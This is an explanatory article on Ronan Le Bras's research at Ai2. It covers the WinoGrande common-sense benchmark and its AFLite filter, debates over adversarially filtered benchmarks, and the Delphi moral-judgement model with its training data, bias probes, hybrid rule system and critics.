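# Ronan Le Bras: machine common sense, the Delphi experiment on moral judgement, and Tülu 3

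## Who is Ronan Le Bras, and how did he test machines for common sense?

Ronan Le Bras is a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Much of Le Bras's work there concerns language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. A recurring question in this work is whether a network that predicts words well has also learned the everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. Le Bras co-authored WinoGrande, a large test of common sense; Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements; and Tülu 3, a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

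Le Bras's views are known from joint papers, often written by large teams, which don't show who wrote what. When Le Bras and co-authors take a general position, they tend to oppose the idea that bigger models are all anyone needs. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3, then one of the largest models, correctly answered only 55% of questions about people's motives and reactions, well below human accuracy. They challenged the "prevalent narrative that only scale is needed".

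### From constraint puzzles to language

Ai2's staff page lists two degrees from Polytechnique Montréal, in computer engineering and software engineering, and a 2016 Cornell doctorate in computer science. Before turning to language, Le Bras worked on constraint reasoning, which means finding values for many unknowns that satisfy a long list of rules at once, as in a very large Sudoku. The applications included designing networks of protected land to connect the habitats of several species and, in materials discovery, breaking measured patterns down into the simpler components that could have produced them. Le Bras also worked on pure mathematics. A 2013 paper proved that double-wheel graphs (two rings of points joined to one hub) are "graceful", meaning that one can number the points so that the differences along the edges run from 1 up to the number of edges, each occurring once. A 2014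 paper took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, the question of whether, in any endless sequence of +1s and −1s, the sums over evenly spaced terms must exceed every bound.

The bibliographic site csauthors lists at least 88 papers by Le Bras between 2009 and 2025. In several of the Cornell papers, people help a solver by spotting structure in a problem that it misses, and Le Bras's doctoral thesis is on the same theme. This was reasonable preparation for the common-sense work at Ai2, in the Mosaic team under Yejin Choi, which depends heavily on crowdworkers, people paid online, usually per item, to write or label examples.

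Ai2's undated staff page lists Le Bras as a research scientist. Many people left the institute in 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* counts at least ten who went to Microsoft, including former chief executive Ali Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-author of Tülu 3. Le Bras is not among those named, but that is only weak evidence that he is still at Ai2.

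### Why a score of 90% was a worry

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, used to compare systems. The best-known benchmark for common sense was the Winograd Schema Challenge, 273 questions that the researchers Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. The questions come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" must mean the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to get both right.

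By 2019 language models were scoring around 90% on a variant of this test. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) doubted that the models had acquired common sense and suspected that the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers. Even experts repeat themselves when they write many questions of one kind, and they include telltale word associations without noticing. In one of the original pairs, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. "Repaired" often appears with "roof" in ordinary text, so a model can answer by counting which words occur together, without understanding what happened. Earlier researchers had found associations like this in 13.5% of the original questions.

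To fix this, Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger test without the giveaways. They paid crowdworkers 40 cents per pair to write new twin sentences that shared at least 70% of their words. To keep the writers from reusing the same few situations, they had each one pick a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article and use it in both sentences. The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, some about two people and others about two objects. Three other workers checked each question, and 68% passed, leaving about 53,000. In the final version, a blank replaces the pronoun and the system chooses which of two names fills it.

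### How AFLite works

The team wrote an algorithm called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) to catch patterns that show up only across thousands of questions and that checking each question separately would miss. It removes the examples that a simple classifier can answer from surface patterns. On WinoGrande, it worked as follows.

1. Take about 6,000 questions and use them to fine-tune RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. Discard these questions afterwards.
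2. Pass the remaining 47,000 questions through the fine-tuned model once and store an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the network. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. Such a classifier only weighs and adds up numbers. Have it guess the answer to every question outside its training set.
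4. Do this 64 times with fresh random draws.
5. Give each question a predictability score: the number of correct guesses divided by the number of guesses, counting only classifiers that did not train on it.
6. Among questions scoring at least 0.75, delete the 500 most predictable. Return to step 3, and stop when a pass finds fewer than 500 to delete or when too few questions remain.

In the first pass each question gets about 50 guesses, so a question that the classifiers answer correctly 45 times scores 0.9 and is a candidate for deletion. At 500 deletions a pass, getting from 47,000 questions to the final 12,282 takes roughly seventy passes. Storing the embeddings makes this many passes practical because it avoids retraining a large model each time, which an earlier method of adversarial filtering required.

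The deleted questions contain patterns that no word list would catch. In one pair, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because it finds "them" exciting, or dull. The classifiers had picked up from the whole set that a positive adjective describes the thing the sentence is positive about, even though the word "exciting" has no particular link to balls. In a pair that survived, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the question is who had less time before school. To check the overall effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide, to measure how far apart the embeddings lay for questions with answer one and questions with answer two. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after deleting questions at random, 2.42 after a filter based on word statistics, and 0.12 after AFLite.

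On the filtered test, people scored 94.0%, based on the majority answer of three crowdworkers. RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT, an older related model, scored 64.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and RoBERTa also scored 50% when given only the words around the blank, so the filtering had removed simple local associations. The team released the deleted questions as extra training material, which brings the total to 43,972.

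According to a footnote, RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all 40,938 training questions, including the ones AFLite had removed. Trained on the 9,248 filtered questions alone, it did no better than chance, whereas training on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered pool took it to 74.7%. The deleted questions therefore helped a great deal, which should hardly have happened if they held only shortcuts and the test questions held none. Either the deleted questions also teach something real, or the test still contains regularities that RoBERTa can find but a linear classifier cannot.

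### The same filter on other datasets

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to benchmarks that other people had built and worked out what the algorithm approximates. For a dataset D, embeddings Φ and a family of simple classifiers M, R(Φ, S, M) is the average accuracy that classifiers from M reach when they train on one part of a subset S of D and predict the rest. The ideal filter finds the subset with the smallest R, subject to a minimum size. Nobody can compute this directly, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of D. But R is a sum of predictability scores, one per example, so repeatedly deleting a batch of the highest-scoring examples is a reasonable greedy approximation.

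The main trial used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras and colleagues cut its 550,000 training examples to 92,000 and also drew a random sample of 92,000 as a control.

| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Original | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
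| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, shown only the second sentence | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the original dataset. A system that isn't given the first sentence can't determine what follows from it, yet it was right 72% of the time, while guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. The random control rules out the smaller training set as the cause of the big drop.

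The last row points to a problem with the filter, because human accuracy fell by ten points too. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on a model's predictions may remove questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, and they suggest that later methods should hold human accuracy constant.

### Does filtering spoil the test?

That admission is close to the main objection. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful about the best models, but argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. If the filtering model has truly mastered part of the task, such as negation, the filter deletes the negation examples along with the flawed ones, and the benchmark no longer covers negation. A later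 model that is very bad at negation then loses no points for it. Researchers can also rank higher with a model that makes different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many.

AFLite seems vulnerable to this. Its classifiers are simple, but they take RoBERTa embeddings as input, and those may already encode what a sentence means. A high predictability score can therefore mean either that the wording gives away the answer or that the question is easy to answer from its meaning, and AFLite can't distinguish between the two.

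Le Bras and colleagues had argued for filtering before this criticism appeared, because researchers who remove biases by hand can only remove the ones they have thought of. The monkey example suggests that this leaves many in place. They also had evidence that filtering doesn't just make the data harder for one model. When they filtered SNLI with a much weaker system's embeddings, RoBERTa still lost 13.7 points. Models trained on filtered data also sometimes did better on other tests. On HANS, a set of questions designed to mislead systems that rely on word overlap, RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered examples got 94.1% of the overlap cases right, against 88.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.6% after training on a random sample of equal size. The advantage was less consistent on other tests. On questions that need knowledge of the world, training on the random sample gave slightly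 better results, 56.4% to 53.9%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the dispute experimentally in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation questions, ran it on four datasets using each of 18 models in turn to do the filtering, and then scored all 18 on the remaining questions. Stronger filtering models made the questions harder for nearly every model, which supports the Ai2 team. But the rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering, and a model's score fell further when the filter used the same pretrained network. On MultiNLI, a relative of SNLI that draws its sentences from several genres, the strongest filter left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a handful of questions to reorder them. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of the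 questions on which human labellers had disagreed, which would account for at least some of the ten points people lost on SNLI.

So AFLite is fairly good for showing how much of a score comes from giveaways, but rather bad for deciding which of two models is better. In WinoGrande itself, RoBERTa supplied the embeddings for the filter and was then the best system tested, so an equally good but unrelated model would probably have scored higher than RoBERTa's 79.1%.

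### Where WinoGrande stands now

The gap to human performance closed quickly. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report a score of 91.2% for UNICORN, a system introduced in a 2021 paper that Le Bras co-authored. They thought the score reflected little progress in common-sense reasoning. They also complain that many filtered questions are not Winograd schemas, because a schema needs both twins and AFLite often deleted one. Without the twin, it is harder to detect when a system has answered by word association. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the questions lack a twin, while Kocijan and colleagues say slightly more than half do.

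People score 94% on the benchmark and a 2021 system scored 91%, which leaves very little room to separate strong models. By 2025 the more interesting work was about what the scores mean. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 1,267 validation questions so that the blank falls at the end of the sentence and the meaning stays the same, dropping 82 as defective. The rewording should make no difference to a model that answers from knowledge of the world, but every model they tried did worse. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B, an older model, fell from 69% to 58%.

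Gevers and colleagues largely rule out the obvious explanation, that the models had memorised the test questions. The training text of the Pythia models is public and contains none of the validation questions, yet the largest Pythia model's score still dropped from 63% to 52%. They conclude that WinoGrande overstates what models can do and that AFLite's protection may no longer work.

The rewording also changed the scoring method, which Gevers and colleagues name as a possible cause of the drop. On the original questions, they filled in each option and compared how probable the model found the words after it. The reworded questions end with the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Google reported 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B on WinoGrande, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66% for the same model before any rewording. That difference suggests how much scoring can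 matter, and it is larger than any fall they attribute to paraphrase on the validation set. The models they tested are also old, none later than 2024, and GPT-4, which scored 87.5% on the original test, was not among them.

### Later tests of reasoning

Le Bras's later joint papers moved from common sense towards multi-step reasoning, and each found a weakness in the models of its day. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Le Bras and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They argued that such models combine fragments of calculations seen in training, so errors accumulate as problems lengthen. *ZebraLogic* (2025), by Bill Yuchen Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, returned to constraint problems, using logic-grid puzzles of adjustable size. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved 81% of them, but accuracy fell sharply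 on the largest, and neither bigger models nor more computing time removed the decline. *SimpleToM*, which Yuling Gu, Le Bras and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. Most models could tell that the shopper did not know, but when asked whether it was reasonable to pay for the can, GPT-4o judged only 15.3% of such cases correctly. *Faith and Fate* is now a dated guide to what language models can do, since those of late 2026 manage far longer chains of reasoning than a three-digit multiplication. The decline *ZebraLogic* found could persist in stronger models but begin at larger puzzles. The *SimpleToM* gap looks the least fundamental, because GPT-4o had the knowledge it needed but did not use it unprompted, and prompting that drew on the shopper's state of mind raised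 its score to 94.7%.

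## How did Delphi learn to predict moral judgements, and how well did it do?

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict in a few words. For example, it labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a 2021 preprint they later revised, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues argued that AI already makes decisions with moral weight, such as when it screens job applications or drives cars, and that it works too fast and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to cover every case. They concluded that AI systems themselves need some knowledge of what people find acceptable. Models at the time had little such knowledge, and GPT-3 rated "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child" as good. This is a reason to want more than oversight, but not necessarily a model that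 gives verdicts. The team mostly proposed Delphi as a component for other AI systems, and said that people should not take moral advice from it.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It lists each contributor's role. Liwei Jiang led the design and development, and Yejin Choi supervised. Le Bras and Chandra Bhagavatula made the first prototypes and ran the proof-of-concept experiments. Le Bras and Jiang collected the annotations for Delphi+, a version retrained with corrected queries from the public. Le Bras also advised on the applications, the public demo and Delphi-Hybrid, a version that adds explicit moral rules. Nine of the co-authors wrote the text and consulted others, including Le Bras, so its philosophical positions are only weak evidence of Le Bras's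 own.

### Whose judgements went in

Le Bras had already helped create two datasets of moral judgements. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from readers. The dataset records roughly how opinion was split, such as six readers out of eight blaming the writer, rather than just labelling the action "wrong". It also has 10,000 dilemmas, each a pair of briefly described actions to compare. In one pair, people thought it worse to leave a parking ticket unpaid than to not want to help a classmate.

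The other dataset, *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), consists of seven-sentence stories by crowdworkers. Each writer was given a norm and wrote a situation, an intention, one action that respects the norm, one that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. Both actions had to achieve the intention, so that they would differ mainly in whether they followed the norm. For a norm about tipping, the intention could be to pay for a meal, but it could not be to leave a tip. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and wants to work off his frustration physically. He goes to a boxing gym to hit the heavy bags, which counts as acceptable.

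Jiang and colleagues combined these with three other datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million judgements on which they trained Delphi.

| Source | What it contributes | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Actions with their situations and intentions | 144,000 |
| SCRUPLES | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
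| Social Bias Frames | Online posts, labelled for offensive or lewd implications | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 |

The total is larger than the number of judgements people made, because the team used templates to turn each judgement into several items. An action from Moral Stories appears six times: alone, with its situation, with its situation and intention, and again in each of these forms as a question. Social Chemistry began as 292,000 rules of thumb. One is that running the blender at 5am is rude. Crowdworkers wrote the rules about situations from Reddit, the *Dear Abby* advice column and a collection of short stories.

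A group of 137 crowdworkers produced Social Chemistry, which makes up 87% of the Norm Bank. Of these workers, 89% identified as white, and almost all had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi reflects the views of educated, white American crowdworkers. Because so few people produced most of the Norm Bank, its 1.7 million examples are not a broad survey of moral opinion.

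Delphi handles two main kinds of question. In free-form mode, it receives a situation and returns a label (good, discretionary or bad) with a phrase such as "it's rude". "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the person. In yes/no mode, it receives a moral statement and agrees or disagrees. The team made the yes/no items by taking a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and flipping the judgement to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The right answers are "yes, it is kind" and "no, it is kind". Yes/no mode is easier because the statement already contains a judgement, and the model only has to accept or reject it.

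### Why examples and not rules

Most earlier work on machine ethics was top-down, starting from stated principles and applying them to cases. Delphi is bottom-up, learning from many judged examples. One of Jiang and colleagues' two reasons for this choice was that principles can conflict. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" falls under a norm against lying and a norm against hurting the people one loves, and neither determines which should take priority. In the preprint they wrote that AI, at least in its current form, could not follow abstract directives in such cases. By 2025 they wrote only that this was challenging for AI. The weaker claim seems right, because the original depended heavily on the models of its day.

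Their other reason is that whoever picks the principles builds their own values into the machine. Learning from other people's judgements reduces this problem but, they concede, doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to choose the datasets, and the team included Social Bias Frames specifically to counter prejudice in the other datasets.

The philosophical model for Delphi is the "decision procedure for ethics" that John Rawls proposed in 1951 but never carried out. The procedure was to put many moral cases to many people, look for patterns in their verdicts, and state those patterns as general principles that would extend to new cases. Delphi learns from people's verdicts at a scale that was impossible in 1951, but it doesn't state general principles, which is the step a philosopher would care about most. Any patterns it finds are stored in the network as numbers that nobody can interpret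 as principles.

Rawls later saw that the procedure had a weakness, because a crowd can share a prejudice. His method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) works "from both ends". People can reject a common judgement that conflicts with their principles of justice, or revise the principles to fit a judgement they hold firmly. Philosophers call the outcome reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi works only from the bottom up, and they offer Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid as first attempts to work from the top down as well.

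### Training and headline scores

The team started from UNICORN, a common-sense model Le Bras had co-developed. UNICORN is a version of T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, further trained on six common-sense benchmarks, including WinoGrande. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) reported the best results at the time on all six. Jiang and colleagues chose UNICORN because moral judgement often depends on facts. For example, you need to know what live current does to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then fine-tuned UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days.

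The common-sense stage added very little. When the team skipped it and trained T5-11B directly on the Norm Bank, the model scored 93.3% on free-form questions, compared with 93.5% for Delphi, and the two tied on yes/no questions. Perhaps a model of that size already has the relevant facts from its general training, or perhaps the Norm Bank rarely tests them.

Delphi's judgements matched people's on 92.8% of unseen Norm Bank items. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% with no examples. The preprint gives the detailed scores behind the Delphi and GPT-3 figures.

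| Accuracy (%) | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three labels | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Free-form, "good" and "discretionary" merged | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Free-form phrases, as rated by people | 91.2 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Yes/no phrases, as rated by people | 94.3 | 81.6 | – | – |

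Delphi's 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, in which three crowdworkers decided whether each answer was plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of 52.3% and 68.1%, which come from automatic label matching, so the comparison mixes two measures. This doesn't inflate Delphi's score, which would be about 96% on the automatic measure. GPT-3 with thirty examples would score about 76% on that measure. Delphi does worse in the top row, where its accuracy falls to 80.4% because it has to separate "good" from "up to you".

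The 60.2% is a poor measure of what GPT-3 had learned. On free-form questions with merged labels, GPT-3 without examples did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, which suggests that the method of getting answers from it had failed. In this condition, the team attached a description of each label to the situation and took the combination to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer.

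### What does it prove to beat GPT-4?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from these scores that general training doesn't fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements, and that AI needs explicit moral teaching. But the comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on 1.4 million items from the same sources as the test, with the same templates and labels. GPT-4 had to guess where a particular group of crowdworkers drew the line between "bad" and "discretionary", and a person with good morals from another country would also lose points for guessing wrong.

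In one experiment, the team trained T5-large, a much smaller model, on just 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or roughly 1,400 items, and it scored 86.9%, compared with GPT-4's 79.5%. Training on the full Norm Bank raised the score only to 93.2%. The 1,400 items probably taught the model the conventions of the dataset, and it already had much of the rest from its general training. It is hard to believe that so few items taught a small model more about morality than GPT-4 had learned. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would score.

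For a better test, Delphi's makers wrote 259 situations by hand instead of taking them from the Norm Bank. They started with simple actions and added details that might change the verdict. Delphi and GPT-3 both disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi accepted it "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3 got 72.6% with thirty examples and 75.4% with three. The journal paper reports a lead of 16.1 points, based on the lower GPT-3 score; the lead over the higher score is 13.3. When an added detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, but by the same amount in only 74.5% of cases. This ability seems to come from seeing actions in context during training. In another trial, a model trained on a mixed 1% of the Norm Bank scored 89.7%, while one trained on seven times as many actions without context scored 87.1%.

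The strongest evidence that training on the Norm Bank teaches a model something general comes from tests on other tasks, because the team gave Delphi, UNICORN and plain T5-11B the same 100 examples of each new task. On questions about duties and excuses from the ETHICS benchmark, where a model has to get four near-identical variants right to earn a point, Delphi scored 49.6%, UNICORN 24.7% and T5-11B 16.9%. Delphi's lead was smaller on a collection of veiled hate speech from Twitter, where it scored 71.0%, T5-11B 67.1% and UNICORN slightly less than T5-11B.

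The team also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program. GPT-2, an older language model, proposed five versions of each next sentence, and Delphi scored them for moral acceptability so the program could keep the best. Readers rated these stories as having more caring characters and happier endings than stories steered by a program that favours cheerful sentences. The quality of the writing was about the same.

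But Delphi could also change its verdict for no good reason. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but said torturing a cat "if others don't see it" was okay. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. It judged performing genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs", apparently because a phrase that usually accompanies good actions outweighed the word "genocide". This suggests that Delphi sometimes adds up the associations of words where a person would weigh a benefit against a harm.

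### The human-rights probe and Delphi+

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of all statements, 6.07% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor and homeless people, and none of those about gender and sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.19%.

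Some of the original failures are therefore probably not prejudice. "Have the right" can describe the law in a particular place as well as what justice requires. Seven of the 38 templates describe violations, such as a group being "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", and there the expected answer is no. A model that answers yes for people from North Korea is correctly describing what happens to them, but is scored as biased. The failures that remain with "should", some of which concern homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to excuse. The probe could also miss prejudice, because it uses the formal language of rights and prejudice often appears in more ordinary sentences. Delphi's failure rate for race and ethnicity was only 0.63%, yet one of the public queries it got wrong was "black people walking towards you at night".

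For Delphi+, Le Bras and Jiang collected judgements on 78,131 queries that people had typed into the public demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected any answer they thought was wrong. The team kept the annotators' differing judgements and added the resulting 200,000 items to the training data. The failure rate on the probe fell from 1.3% to 0.7% overall and from 6.07% to 2.02% for socio-economic groups. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed.

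Jiang and colleagues present this as a step towards Rawls's top-down approach, since they chose the topics with justice in mind. That description is rather generous, because the judgements still came from crowdworkers. Delphi+ can therefore correct a prejudice only where most annotators don't share it. In a footnote to the preprint, Jiang and colleagues themselves call the approach "still bottom-up".

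### Delphi-Hybrid

The description "both bottom-up and top-down" fits Delphi-Hybrid better, because it adds written rules and a procedure for settling conflicts. It handles a query such as "shooting a bear to save your child" as follows.

1. Split the query into its parts, "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Have GPT-3 write paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and discard any whose meaning has drifted.
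2. Have Delphi label the query, the parts and the paraphrases as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Run the event through COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge, which lists likely motives, preconditions and effects. For killing a bear, the list includes wanting to protect oneself and needing a gun.
4. Count the morally loaded terms in COMET's list and apply rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". One rule gives "neutral" when the signs of protecting life outweigh the signs of killing.
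5. Treat every judgement from Delphi and from the rules as a node in a graph, and draw an edge between any two that contradict each other.
6. Decide which nodes to keep, and take a majority vote among them.

The sixth step is a constraint problem of the kind Le Bras had studied at Cornell. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system keeps node i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the node's weight. The weight is 3 for Delphi's judgement of the whole query or a paraphrase, and 1 for its judgement of a part or for a rule. Each edge between nodes i and j has its own variable xᵢⱼ, also 0 or 1. The system maximises

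Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The first sum increases with each node the system keeps, and heavier nodes increase it more. The condition forces xᵢⱼ to 0 when the system keeps both ends of an edge and lets it be 1 otherwise, so the second sum adds a point for every contradiction resolved.

Suppose that one "neutral" node of weight 3 contradicts four "negative" nodes with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. Keeping all five nodes gives a score of 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9, with no points for resolving contradictions. Dropping the neutral node loses 3 points but resolves four contradictions, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10. No other choice scores higher, so the verdict is negative.

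A vote among the five would have given the same answer, but the weights can also overturn a majority. Suppose two neutral nodes of weight 3 each contradict all three negative nodes of weight 1, giving six edges. Keeping every node scores 9, as does keeping only the negative ones. Keeping only the neutral nodes scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the verdict is neutral even though most of the nodes were negative.

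Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries from the public demo that were hard for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues call the gain relatively sizeable, but they had picked the hard queries partly because Delphi did poorly on them, so almost any reasonable system that makes different mistakes would have done better. The stronger argument for Delphi-Hybrid is that a person can inspect it. In the graph for "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the fragment "achieve a greater good" as positive, while "mass genocide", the rule against killing and the final verdict were all negative. Someone who disagrees with a verdict can find the judgement responsible and change a rule or a weight, whereas plain Delphi would have to be retrained on different examples.

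## What did critics object to in Delphi, and do the replies hold?

On 14 October 2021 Ai2 opened Ask Delphi, a website where anyone could describe a situation and get Delphi's verdict on it. Ai2 had built it mainly for AI researchers, but it spread quickly on social media, and GeekWire reported three million different queries within a few weeks. By July 2022, when the team revised the *Delphi* (2021) preprint, the total had passed four million.

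Many visitors tried to catch Delphi out, and they did so easily. Delphi classed genocide as wrong, but classed it as okay when people added "if it makes everybody happy". Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked about killing one person to save others, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Japan Times (2021). Delphi's answers opposed killing one person to save one other, supported killing one to save 100, and opposed killing one to save 101. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, who work on machine ethics at the University of Pittsburgh, asked about spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's children in a 2022 essay for the Carnegie Council. Delphi classed spending $15,000 or even $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful.

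People share the funniest failures, so these examples don't show how often Delphi went wrong. GeekWire's figures give a better idea, with Delphi agreeing with human judgements over 90% of the time in the lab and a little over 80% outside it. But a test that marks answers one at a time can't detect the problem with Austerweil's three answers, which is that someone could defend any one of them but couldn't sensibly hold all three.

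Within days, Ai2 put up a disclaimer. It then added three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking a question, and filters to correct the output. When Dazed tried the genocide question again in early November, Delphi answered that genocide was wrong. Version 1.0.4 also dropped an earlier verdict that it is immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. According to Allen and Karlan, the researchers admitted in a blog post that they had made mistakes and were surprised by how hostile the testing was. The filters probably did less than the corrected answers suggest, because a filter catches phrasings that people have complained about but misses those nobody has tried.

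Yejin Choi called it "an irrational response" to think that Ai2 was setting up a new moral authority. Choi told GeekWire that people also behave in ethically informed ways without becoming authorities over each other. But Choi dismissed the concern too quickly. Ai2 had named the system after an oracle and let it answer any question with a flat verdict, so visitors had some reason to see it as a moral authority.

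Some critics would have objected to Delphi even if its answers had been better. Mike Cook wrote in a tweet, quoted by Dazed, that no "working" version of Delphi was possible. Talat, Blix and colleagues argued for this view in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of the launch. They revised and broadened the paper as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), where they call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy".

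### Are these all moral judgements?

Talat and colleagues argue that much of what Delphi learned is not about morality. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee, both for a Mormon and for a pregnant person. Someone with an allergy who drinks soy milk is unwise but wrongs nobody. The word "should" adds to the confusion, because "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. Talat and colleagues count only the last as an ethical question.

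Jiang and colleagues reply in the 2025 article that they mixed moral and social norms on purpose, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between the two. This is a fair answer for etiquette. Wearing bright orange to a funeral breaks a convention, but it can also hurt the mourners, and it's hard to separate the bad manners from the unkindness. The reply doesn't help with the soy milk example, where no social norm is at stake. Delphi's phrases keep some of these distinctions, such as "dangerous" for mixing bleach with ammonia and "rude" for talking loudly in a library. The three-way label loses them, so a program that used only the label would treat a risk to oneself like a wrong done to someone else.

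### What a one-line description leaves out

Delphi's only input is a short text, and nobody can list in advance which other details will matter. The text itself can be ambiguous, as in "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", where the cheeseburger may be the weapon or may belong to the victim. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them.

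The team's best evidence on this point is that Delphi's verdicts change when it gets relevant detail. It rated ignoring a phone call from the boss as bad, including when the call came "during workdays", but its verdict changed when the person was in a meeting. This ability is real, but it depends on the user thinking to mention the meeting, because Delphi doesn't prompt for missing details. Jiang and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that future systems will have to go beyond simple input and output.

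A good part of moral judgement is deciding which facts matter, and whoever writes a one-line description of a situation has already done this. This is still a problem in testing the moral competence of AI systems, a subject on which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar have surveyed 69 papers. In *Discerning What Matters*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual short vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse. Newer models may have closed the gap, but the result suggests that Delphi's high scores, which came almost entirely from ready-made snippets, would overstate how well it handles a situation that nobody has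 summarised for it.

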